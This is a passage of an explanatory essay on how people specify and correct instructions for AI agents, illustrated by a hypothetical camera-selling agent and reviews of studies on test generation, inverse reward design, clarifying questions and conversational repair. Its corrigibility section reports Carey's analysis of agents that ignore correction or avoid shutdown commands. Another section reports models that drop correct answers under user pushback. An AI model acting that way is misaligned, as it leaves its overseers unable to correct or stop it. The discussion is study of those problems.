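In a simulation, a copy of the agent negotiates with a second model that plays the buyer, as in the camera study. If a failure happens in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Thirty runs therefore have a 79% chance of revealing a failure that happens one time in 20, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that happens one time in 100. Extra runs cost little, but somebody has to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 30 transcripts would take the seller five hours, which she values at $150, or half the camera's minimum price. She would do better to list the promises the agent made in each run and read only the transcripts that contain strange promises.

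The formula also works only if simulated buyers behave like real ones, and a model asked for typical cases tends to produce easy ones. When Lee and Kahng had a model write typical comments, about 3% of them exposed a failure. The figure was 50% when they asked for comments that would make the moderator fail, and 64% when they asked for comments on which the current instructions were unclear. The last request was the best at finding gaps, but these figures don't measure how often an agent would fail with real buyers, because the harder cases were chosen for their difficulty.

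*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps members of online communities design a bot together. The system generates cases that target three faults in the bot's instructions: ambiguous phrases, wording that fits too few situations, and likely side effects on the community. A model picks out a suspect phrase and writes a message that might expose the fault. After the bot answers, a model checks whether the answer illustrates the problem.

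Ninety people each compared five of these targeted cases with five ordinary ones for the same bot. Most thought the targeted set revealed more ways to improve the instructions, while one said an ordinary set "shows the bot doing its job correctly". Their ratings of individual cases differed less, averaging 4.1 for targeted cases and 3.5 for ordinary ones.

The seller could ask a model to do the same with her own criteria. "In a public place by day", for instance, covers both a busy café and an empty car park at the edge of town. If a buyer suggested the car park, she would see what she had left out.

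### Letting the agent lead

Goyal and colleagues propose that agents take the lead in this work. The agent would simulate negotiations to learn what information it needs, ask its user hypothetical questions about the most likely situations, and draft default limits for her to edit. Their participants had asked for suggested limits like these. The agent would also explain how a negotiation might go wrong, so that the user knows what to expect.

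A hypothetical question, such as "A buyer offers $295 and can collect today. Should I accept?", makes the user decide. But each question takes some of her attention, and she may answer carelessly when no real buyer is waiting. Editing defaults is quicker because she only has to change the ones she dislikes. However, she may leave a limit alone because she never thought about it, and the agent may treat her silence as agreement. For the most important limits, the agent could describe the situation and leave the answer blank.

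However, an agent that misunderstands the task may also fail to ask about the cases that matter. If the seller's agent takes "would rather meet" as a mild preference, a sale by post looks ordinary to it, so it has no reason to ask about one. It will probably ask about instructions it finds unclear, but not about one it has confidently misread.

The studies of generated cases don't remove this worry. Botender used the same model, GPT-4.1, to run the bot and write the test cases, so the bot and the tests could share a blind spot. Lee and Kahng divided the possible comments into 24 categories. Students who were given generated cases covered 58% of the categories, while students who had to invent their own covered 49%. Some of the missed categories may not have mattered, and the students had only ten minutes. But neither study counted the important cases that its system failed to produce.

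Kuo and colleagues also ran a five-day trial in six communities on the chat platform Discord, where 31 people set up 69 tasks for their bots and saved 800 test cases. Participants were more likely to revise a bot's instructions in response to generated cases than for other reasons. This is good evidence that people will use such cases, but weaker evidence that the cases produce better bots, because participants were paid, had to create or edit a proposal every day, and had no version without generated cases for comparison.

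The seller can test her agent's list against failures she already knows about. She gives a fresh copy the original instructions, without mentioning what went wrong, and asks which ten situations should be settled before it starts. If the list omits both the distant buyer and the visit to her home at night, she shouldn't trust the agent to find problems she hasn't met yet. A list that includes them is only mildly reassuring, because plenty of buyers ask for delivery.

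The agent can propose cases, but it probably shouldn't be the only source. The seller should write down her own cases first, so that the agent's list doesn't narrow her thinking, and then ask a different model for more. Different models can miss the same cases, so messages from buyers in her earlier sales would be an even better source.

### Previewing the plan

An agent can also show its planned actions before taking them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* with Pista, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel.

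They began with eight people, who used an early version to work out orders for a food warehouse. This version carried out its plan one step at a time, and users could correct each step. Three participants had trouble stating their goals and constraints at the start. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. All eight wanted help finding things to question, which the camera seller also has difficulty doing.

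The finished version of Pista therefore starts with an overview of its planned actions and a list of decisions the user may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. She can edit, remove or reorder these, or add her own. Pista then pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains what it did, displays the formula, and suggests questions and possible changes. If she changes a step that later steps depend on, Pista reworks the later steps and keeps the old version for comparison.

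Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with a plain version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and summarised them. The results were about equally good, meeting 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the plain agent. Participants found slightly more problems when using Pista, 2.12 per session compared with 1.75. They also wrote much shorter prompts, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They needed fewer prompts too. The average was 4.00 with the plain agent, while the paper gives Pista's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

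People said they felt more in control with Pista, and they described the agent's actions in more detail. Some of that detail may have come directly from the explanations on the screen. Nine of the 16 participants used the editable list of decisions, and several said it drew their attention to discrepancies they would have missed. But the study tested the list together with the pauses and the other features, so the list's separate effect is unknown.

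A preview may also reassure people too much. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead users. People typically go wrong with a preview by approving a plan because it sounds sensible, without comparing it with what they want.

Previews suit spreadsheets better than negotiations because a spreadsheet agent controls every step, while a sale also depends on what the buyer does. The camera agent can't predict how a sale will go, but it can tell the seller how it would respond to a particular request from a buyer. Just before accepting an offer, it can also show her the exact message it plans to send, which she can read in a few seconds.

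### The seller's table of cases

Using her own cases and the ones that two models suggested, the seller writes the following table. The figures are illustrative.

| Situation | What the agent may do | When it must ask her |
|---|---|---|
| A local buyer offers slightly less than $300 | Reply that the price is $300 | If the buyer's final offer is between $290 and $299 |
| A buyer opens with less than $150 | Decline once and stop replying | Never |
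| A buyer requests a phone call | Offer to answer questions in the chat | If the buyer insists and has already offered at least $300 |
| A buyer uses a professional negotiator | Negotiate in writing within the same limits | Before agreeing to any new condition, or if someone other than the buyer will pay or collect |
| A buyer with good ratings wants the camera posted | Quote a price that leaves her $300 after tracked and insured post | Before accepting |
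| A buyer wants to try the camera before paying | Offer a test when they meet | Never, because she would refuse anything else |
| A buyer wants to collect from her home | Suggest the café by the station, during the day | Before giving out her address |
| Anything else | Tell the buyer that it will reply later | Before making any promise |

The first row took her longest. She had written "never less than $300", but then imagined a buyer who offered $295 and could collect at lunchtime, and realised she would accept. If she lowered the limit to $290, though, the agent might settle for $290 with a buyer who would have paid $300. So she kept the asking price firm and had the agent bring her the final offers that came close.

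In the phone call case, the seller cares about having a record. One participant in the camera study disliked phone calls and was pleased to leave them to the agent, but pointed out that a user who isn't on the call doesn't know what the agent is discussing. The seller can read a chat afterwards, but she may never find out about a promise made by phone.

She doesn't mind who negotiates for a buyer, even if it's a professional. But a skilled negotiator may offer a good price in return for something her instructions don't cover, such as a right to return the camera within 30 days. So the agent must ask about new conditions even when the price is above her limit.

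When the agent asks her a question, it should give her enough information to answer. All ten participants in the camera study thought that a notification without context would be unhelpful, and one wanted notifications to mention the best price so far. For example, "A buyer has offered $292, can collect today, and the next best offer is $280" is more useful than "Please review an offer".

### When to stop

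The seller could keep imagining new buyers indefinitely. She can reasonably stop when new cases no longer lead her to change her instructions, or when the remaining errors would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

She can easily apply the first rule too soon. Suppose she tries ten new cases and none changes her instructions. If one case in four would still change them, the chance of this happening would be about 6%. The ten cases therefore give her some confidence that her instructions cover most cases, but she could easily have missed a rare one.

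New cases may also stop helping because the method has reached its limit. When Lee and Kahng simulated eight rounds of testing and revision, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 51.7% in the first round and levelled off at about 59% by the seventh, so the instructions still produced the wrong decision on about two comments in five. Lee and Kahng think the remaining errors lay near subtle boundaries in the simulated users' policies. Before she stops testing, the seller should try a few cases from a source she hasn't used, such as a friend who sells cameras.

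The second rule depends on what an error would cost. Suppose considering another case takes her a minute, worth 50 cents. The case has a 10% chance of changing her instructions, and a 10% chance that a buyer ever does what it describes. If the mistake would cost her $20, considering the case saves her 0.1 × 0.1 × $20 = 20 cents on average, so she should stop. If she could lose a $300 camera, it saves her $3, so she should go on. She can therefore spend less time on ways buyers might haggle than on ways she could lose the camera.

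The last row of the table makes many of the remaining errors less harmful, because an unexpected request leads to a delay instead of a promise. But it works only if the agent recognises that the other rows don't cover a request, so she should still approve every sale herself.

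## Inferring the intended goal from the instructions that failed

The seller's table tells her agent to delay whenever a buyer asks for something the table doesn't cover. Eventually somebody has to work out what she would want, and the best guide is what she has already said, even though some of it led to a sale she disliked. The agent would repeat the failure if it kept obeying her words literally, but if it discarded them all, it would also ignore her $300 minimum. Some researchers in robotics and planning instead treat instructions as evidence of the person's goal. The seller chose her words with certain situations in mind, so the agent can work out which goals would have made that choice sensible.

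### Inverse reward design

This research often expresses a goal as a reward function, which scores outcomes so that the agent can look for the actions with the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. If the robot then encounters lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight in, because she never thought to penalise lava.

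Their robot reasons about why Alice chose that reward:

1. Alice states a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations she imagined.
2. The robot considers many rewards she might really want, and works out how likely each would have made her to state the one she did.
3. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on dirt and grass. Her choice therefore can't tell the robot which of them she wants.
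4. The robot is cautious where the likely rewards disagree, so it goes around the lava.

In symbols, let s be the reward Alice stated, w a reward she might really want, and M the situations she imagined. Each reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of steps on grass. Let φ(s) be the average count of each feature when a robot follows s in M. Multiplying each count by its weight in w and adding the results gives w · φ(s), the value of that behaviour to Alice if w is what she wants. The probability that she states s is then:

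P(s | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w · φ(s))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β rises she more reliably picks a reward that works in M. Bayesian updating then gives the probability of each reward she might want:

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(s)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before the robot learns what Alice stated, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w · φ(s′)) over every reward s′ she could have stated. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a candidate from being favoured just because it gives every route a high score. Computing Z(w) exactly is usually impractical because each s′ requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of rewards or pretend that Alice demonstrated the behaviour β times and infer her goal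 from the demonstrations.

What the agent can infer depends heavily on the situations in M. Suppose the seller told her agent only to "get the best price", when she could have said "get the best price in person". The agent starts with a 50% probability that she minds posting the camera. If she was imagining only local buyers, both instructions would have led to the same sale, so the agent learns nothing from her choice of words and the probability stays at 50%.

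If she was also imagining distant buyers, her silence about posting is evidence that she doesn't mind it. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1. If she minds, "best price" leads to a posted sale worth 2 points less to her than a local one, and she would choose those words about 12% of the time. If she doesn't mind, the posted sale is worth 1 point more, and she would choose them about 73% of the time. The probability that she minds falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 14%. An agent that wrongly assumes she considered distant buyers would be fairly confident that she is happy to post the camera.

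People interpret each other in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". But the listener can conclude this only if the speaker has seen all the apples.

The method assumes the instruction is right for the situations the person imagined. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 study, distinguishes three ways a stated reward can go wrong. It may give the right aims the wrong weights, measure an aim in the wrong way, or cover too narrow a range of cases. Inverse reward design is best suited to the third. If the seller set a $300 minimum for a camera that sells for $450, her instruction was wrong even for the local buyers she had in mind, and the agent would rely on it too much.

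### Caution in Lavaland

Once the robot has a range of likely rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of them and choose the route with the best worst-case score across that sample. Choosing the route with the best average score would ignore the robot's uncertainty, because it would treat the average reward as certain.

This rule needs a reference point to compare scores against. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a robot in serious doubt tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the robot's typical behaviour in the imagined situations, the robot tries to stick to that behaviour. This second reference worked best in the tests. For the camera agent, it would mean continuing to answer in the chat when a buyer proposes something new.

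The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain. The designer wrote the reward for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In one test, the robot could identify lava but had no reason to trust the weight lava had in the stated reward. In another, two sensors had given matching readings for every square on the original map, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both tests, the robot that inferred Alice's goal entered lava less often than the literal robot.

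In two harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no label for lava. The results were about as good when the stated reward used those numbers directly. When a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

No real designer took part. The researchers picked the stated rewards at random in the simple tests and set them by hand in the harder ones, so the experiment can't show whether people choose rewards as the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A similarly cautious camera agent might turn away a buyer who offers $500 and sends an insured courier. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this problem.

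### When the person is wrong about the agent

The seller may have imagined the right buyers but still given bad instructions because she was wrong about her agent. For example, if she thought it could only type, she had no reason to mention phone calls. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that false beliefs about what an agent can and will do are a basic cause of badly stated goals.

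In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot would use the nearest leaves, which are stale, but the user wants good ones. He also suggests a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, climbs it, takes the good leaves from the cupboard and makes the tea. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders, but it can still work out what the user expected the plan to achieve.

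The method assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it. It simulates his plan in the world as he imagines it and lists everything that would be true at the end: there is tea, the leaves are good, the robot has used the ladder, and so on. His real goal must include what he asked for and must lie somewhere within this list. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. If it can achieve everything on the list in the real world, it does so without asking.
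2. Otherwise, it estimates how likely each item is to be part of the goal, and how much an answer about that item would help to settle whether the goal is achievable.
3. It asks about the most useful item first, for example "Do you need me to use the ladder?"
4. It stops when the user insists on something impossible, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything he has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about.

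The estimate in step 2 uses the length of the user's plan. For an item f, it is:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β × |C(plan) − C(plan for f)|)

C(plan) is the number of steps in the user's plan, and C(plan for f) is the number in the shortest plan he would expect to achieve both his stated goal and f. A large β means he seldom takes needless steps. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do, but it makes sense if the leaves have to be good. Wanting to use the ladder for its own sake would explain the extra steps equally well, so the robot has to ask whether he cares about it. Once the user says he doesn't, the robot can look for another way to get the good leaves. In this example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

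Mechergui and Sreedharan then tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, deleting one part of each goal and giving the simulated user false beliefs about the robot's actions. In 13 problems, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. In the hardest, it asked an average of about 29 out of a possible 55 questions. In block-stacking puzzles, which had at most eight items to ask about, it often asked about nearly all of them.

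The method asks about particular outcomes because a general question such as "Is that all you want?" is bound to fail, since nobody would think to specify that tea needs water. The agent could also use the seller's own suggestions to decide what to ask her. If she tells it to read a buyer's reviews but it can't access them on the marketplace, it can ask whether she would be satisfied with payment in advance.

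In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state but has mixed up its two switches. She rewards pressing the switch she believes is safe, so the machine ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that produced the right result would look wrong to her. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for an agent to recover, contrary to what inverse reward design assumes.

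The example depends on rewarding the press of a switch. If she could reward the safe state directly, the same reward would work however the switches were wired. This suggests that people should describe the outcome they want, especially when they aren't sure how the agent works. The seller's "must meet" specified a method, and her later criteria came closer to describing the outcome, a safe exchange.

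Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a person expects as a set of states to reach or avoid. Their algorithm examines every plan that would be best under the stated reward if the person's beliefs were correct. States that all these plans visit may be goals, and states that none of them visit may be forbidden. The agent looks for a plan that would actually reach the possible goals and avoid the possibly forbidden states, and it asks about particular states when it can't find one.

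They tested their algorithm on simulated grids with up to 144 squares, where it asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than four minutes. It never violated an expectation, because it was given the person's exact beliefs and truthful answers, neither of which a camera agent would have. A much simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That version left out the original's calculation of probabilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

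### The value of asking

A question is worth asking if the answer could improve the agent's decision by enough to outweigh the interruption. Suppose the seller hadn't written the row about phone calls, and a serious buyer insists on one. As an illustration, say the call is worth +20 to the seller if she cares only about the price, and −50 if she also minds the agent speaking for her where she can't hear it. Declining is worth 0, asking her subtracts 3, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that she minds.

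The agent asks whether she minds. If she says she doesn't, it makes the call, and otherwise it declines. Suppose it has already seen her object in a similar case, and the probability of that objection is 0.9 if she minds and 0.1 if she doesn't. The probability that she minds then rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%.

| Choice | Before the objection | After the objection |
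|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 | 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 50 = −43 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 − 3 = 7 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −1 |

After the objection, the agent does best to decline without asking. In general, it should call without asking only if the probability that she minds is below 6%, and decline without asking only if that probability is above 85%. Between those values it should ask. This range is wide because an unwanted call would be much worse than a question.

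The calculation covers only one call. If the seller's answer would settle two calls, asking after the objection would be worth 0.1 × 2 × 20 − 3 = 1, so the agent should ask after all. An agent that weighs each decision separately could keep declining calls the seller would have welcomed, and she might never find out.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation to language-model agents. If b is the agent's current set of probabilities, V(b) is the expected value of its best action given b, and b_y is what b becomes after the answer y, the value of question q is:

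VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over all possible answers. The agent subtracts each question's cost from its value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. For the phone call, V(b) is 0 and the expected value after an answer is 10, so the question is worth 10, or 7 after subtracting its cost.

The language model itself estimates how likely each possible intention is, predicts how the person would answer a question if they had that intention, and then estimates the probabilities again as if it had received that answer. To keep this manageable, the agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

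Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. This treats a wrong animal guess the same as a wrong diagnosis, although the researchers valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly.

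The tests provided a scale for measuring success, but the camera agent would have to estimate how much an unwanted call matters to the seller. Also, if the agent has confidently misread something, the calculation gives it no reason to ask about it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes closer to addressing recovery. In one of its examples, the agent asks a question after its first call to a software tool fails for lack of information. The agent can see that a tool call failed, but a sale that disappoints the seller looks like a success to it until she complains.

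*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives its simulated users fixed wishes, as CoShop and *ACCORD* do. It tells the simulated user what it meant by its original question, and the user dismisses any question that this background can't answer. A real user might still be undecided, like a seller who doesn't know yet whether she minds phone calls.

### A wrong model of how people choose

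All of these methods need an account of how a person's goals lead to her words and reactions. If the account is wrong, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their account is simple and ignores systematic biases. They planned to study real people and model such biases in later work.

In the phone example, the agent assumes that the seller would object only 10% of the time if she didn't mind calls. If she complains readily and the true figure is 50%, the same objection raises the probability that she minds to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and asking is worth about 4. The agent should then ask, although it would have declined to under the 10% assumption. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation with several different assumptions about the person and ask her whenever they lead to different decisions.

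An agent can also test its model of what a person wants before relying on it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) discusses an earlier proposal in which the agent follows the person's orders for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, the agent keeps following orders.

Carey points out that the check fails if the agent can't distinguish between two actions when the difference matters to the person. An agent selling a camera might record both "reply in the chat" and "reply by phone" as "reply to the buyer". It would then predict the seller's choice correctly every time but still phone every buyer, even if the seller wanted it to reply in the chat.

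### Goals that are not on the list

That agent's mistake is in its representation, the features it uses to describe a task. If the features don't include whether the seller can see the conversation, no weighting of them can express what she wants. Inverse reward design has the same limitation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation of the true one. Loci also depends on its candidates including the right answer.

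Bayesian updating can hide the fact that the true goal is missing from the agent's list, as it did with the two readings of "would rather meet", but the agent may still be able to detect the omission. Suppose the seller's real concern is privacy, which isn't on the list, and she complains, "He has my number now!" The agent gives this complaint a probability of 0.01 if she minds the agent speaking for her and 0.001 if she cares only about price. Starting from equal probabilities, it becomes 91% confident that she minds it speaking for her. But the complaint was very unlikely on either explanation, with an average probability of only 0.0055, which is a sign that her real goal may be missing from the list.

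Bobu and colleagues used this kind of sign in 2018 robotics research. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes how a robot using this approach typically loses confidence and chooses not to act when it sees a person do something unlikely under all of its hypotheses. This is a sound response for an agent that can safely wait, but it doesn't reveal the missing goal, so somebody still has to suggest one.

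The person may be best able to find such gaps. Peng (2023) argues in *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* that robots should use people to find and correct them before trying to learn the task. In her experiments, users identified the cause of a failure more accurately when a system asked them for feedback than when they only watched the robot. The seller could likewise read her agent's description of a phone call and notice that it doesn't mention who can hear.

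A language model can also suggest goals in ordinary words, so nobody has to fix the list in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GOOD that adds and removes goals during a conversation. A user might start by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake that serves 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy.

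After each exchange, GOOD proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones, and ranks the rest. In one version, a language model compares the sets in pairs and picks the more likely one given the conversation. GOOD records each set's wins and losses and acts on sets that win often enough. Users can read the goals, which are in plain language, and the system can bring up doubtful ones in conversation.

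Ma and colleagues report that GOOD served users' wishes better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly, in grocery shopping, simulated housework and coding. The conversations were synthetic and a language model graded most of the results, though the researchers also checked its judgments against people's. An open list of goals makes it easier to add "she doesn't want strangers to have her number". But the same model proposes and ranks the goals, so it could miss the same thing in both steps, as with Botender. The researchers don't claim that the method finds the best answer.

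### Whether the agent still accepts correction

An agent that infers goals may become so confident in its estimate that it stops responding to the person it is meant to help. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats a definition of a corrigible agent as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Uncertainty seems to give an agent a reason to cooperate, because if it doesn't know what the seller wants, her order to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad for her.

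Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how this can fail even when the agent updates its beliefs correctly. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks and have already stacked two. The person wants shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side. The robot suspects the person wants shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side.

A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would always make this move, while someone who wanted B would make it half the time. If b is the probability it gave to A beforehand, the new probability is:

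b / (b + 0.5 × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

A robot that starts with a 25% belief in A reaches only 40%, so it puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. If its initial belief is below one third, no move by the person can prevent this.

In their solution, the robot assumes that the person chose her move partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted B could have avoided confusion by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. In the idealised case of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of A whatever it believed before. The method can identify the goal exactly when the person has a distinct signal for each goal and loses nothing by using it.

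Real people may not choose their actions so carefully, and earlier researchers worried that assuming they do would make robots more sensitive to errors in their model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption at least makes the robot more responsive to what the person does. This helps when the person is trying to correct the robot, but a robot that reads a signal into a careless move will confidently do the wrong thing. Their test used a small block-building problem with simulated choices. For a camera agent, the safest course is to treat an objection as deliberate even when it could be a passing remark.

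Carey describes a worse failure, in which a programming error makes the agent misjudge what is good for the person. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a reversed sign makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. The agent then prefers the risky action whatever the person wants, so no order from her can change its choice. Earlier proofs that uncertain agents have reason to obey don't apply here, because they depend on the agent's probabilities being correct.

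In the phone calculation, the same error would make the seller's objection count in favor of calling. Suppose the agent records the −50 as +50. Before she objects, it values the call at 35. After she objects, it is 90% confident that she minds, so the value rises to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 47.

Carey considers several remedies. The programmers could make the agent shut down on command regardless of its calculations. The person can then avoid the large loss, unless the agent can avoid situations where the command works. If the programmers reward shutting down, the agent may shut itself down when nothing is wrong. They could instead compensate it for the reward it loses by shutting down, but in the version he examines, it will still avoid the command for even a tiny benefit.

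He recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't produce one.

Language-model agents don't usually choose actions by computing explicit rewards, so Carey's examples don't show how often these agents would resist correction. The examples do give another reason to prefer remedies that work whether or not the agent cooperates, such as withholding its permission to make phone calls.

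## Correcting the agent: continue, restart or take over

The seller's agent has given a stranger her home address and agreed that he can collect the camera at 9 p.m. She has paused the agent. She knows that her instructions had a gap, and she knows what she wants instead. She can correct the agent and let it continue in the same conversation, start a fresh copy with rewritten instructions, or finish the sale herself. Continuing is tempting because the conversation is already open and she can type a complaint in seconds. Whether it works depends on how the agent responds to the correction and what else is in the conversation.

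### How often developers correct their agents

Developers often correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software repositories and used language models to label what the developers wrote. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, and in about 46% they pushed back after it had finished. Together these covered 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

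Although this is half of all turns, much of it is ordinary work. Pushback includes rejecting the result, reporting that something is broken and supplying information the agent lacked. The labelling model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The combined figure was 44% in the first release of *SWE-chat*, but the later release covers over three times as many repositories and a different mix of agents, so the rise doesn't show that agents got worse.

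Many interruptions came just as the agent finished planning and was about to act. That step came right before 14.7% of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1% of the agents' steps. It is a good time to object because there is nothing to undo yet.

The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which someone abandoned the agent's work entirely are usually missing from the collection, so the data cover people who correct an agent and carry on much better than people who give up on it.

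### Repair, and agents that give in

People routinely correct misunderstandings in conversation, and conversation analysts call this repair. Schegloff and colleagues (1977) used the term for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. A repair has three parts: a trouble source, such as an ambiguous phrase; an initiation, which signals the problem; and a completion, which solves it. Either person can start or complete a repair, though people generally prefer speakers to repair their own words.

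The seller sees that her agent has promised to post the camera and writes, "By 'would rather meet' I meant that I don't want to post it". Analysts call this a third-position repair because her instruction came first, the agent's response came second and showed her the misunderstanding, and her correction comes third. Asking "Are you sure?" would only initiate a repair, leaving the agent to find both the problem and the solution.

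Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five models respond to such challenges in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* They gave each model 2,511 answerable maths problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones. They then tried three follow-ups to each reply, each in a separate run: "Are you sure?", a question asking whether the model was sure of its particular answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?", a number they chose because it was never the right answer. The ranges below cover all three follow-ups on the answerable problems.

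| Model | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never gave up a right answer, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 corrected about two thirds of its wrong answers and abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right ones. A model that yields to every correction is unreliable too, because it agrees whether or not the correction is right. Suppose the seller misremembers and tells her agent that her minimum was $320. A good agent would point out that she wrote $300 and ask whether she wants to change it. An agent that apologises and accepts the new figure may turn away a buyer she would have accepted.

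The figures for wrong answers are rough. Claude got 98% of these problems right, so its correction rate is based on only about 50 wrong answers. More importantly, the first two follow-ups didn't say what was wrong, and the third suggested a wrong answer, so the study can't show how well a model responds to a user who explains its mistake accurately.

It does show the harm in guessing. When Claude had given an answer to a problem with no solution, it corrected itself in 34–46% of cases after the two neutral questions, but in only 13% after the user proposed 36. If the seller isn't sure why the agent went wrong, she should describe the result she objects to and leave out her theory.

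### How models get lost in a conversation

An agent can accept a correction and still do badly because it keeps relying on its earlier mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that together contained the same information. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

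In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. When the problem is split into pieces, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later mentions the rate, the target and the melting. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could attempt an answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

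Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, usually testing each model ten times on each instruction. They compared giving a model the original instruction, giving it the instruction as a list of pieces in a single message, and giving it one piece per turn. With the list, models scored 95.1% as well as with the original, so the rewording wasn't the main problem.

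The paper gives average performance as 90% with full instructions and 65% over several turns, a fall of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The abstract reports a fall of 39% because it averages each model's percentage loss on each task, which gives low-scoring tasks as much influence as high-scoring ones. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths, a loss of 21 points or 23%, and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries, a loss of 13 points or 50%. The 90% can't be an average over all six tasks, because no model averaged above 79% on them even with full instructions. The 39% is the better summary of the whole experiment, as long as it is read as a relative loss and not as 39 percentage points.

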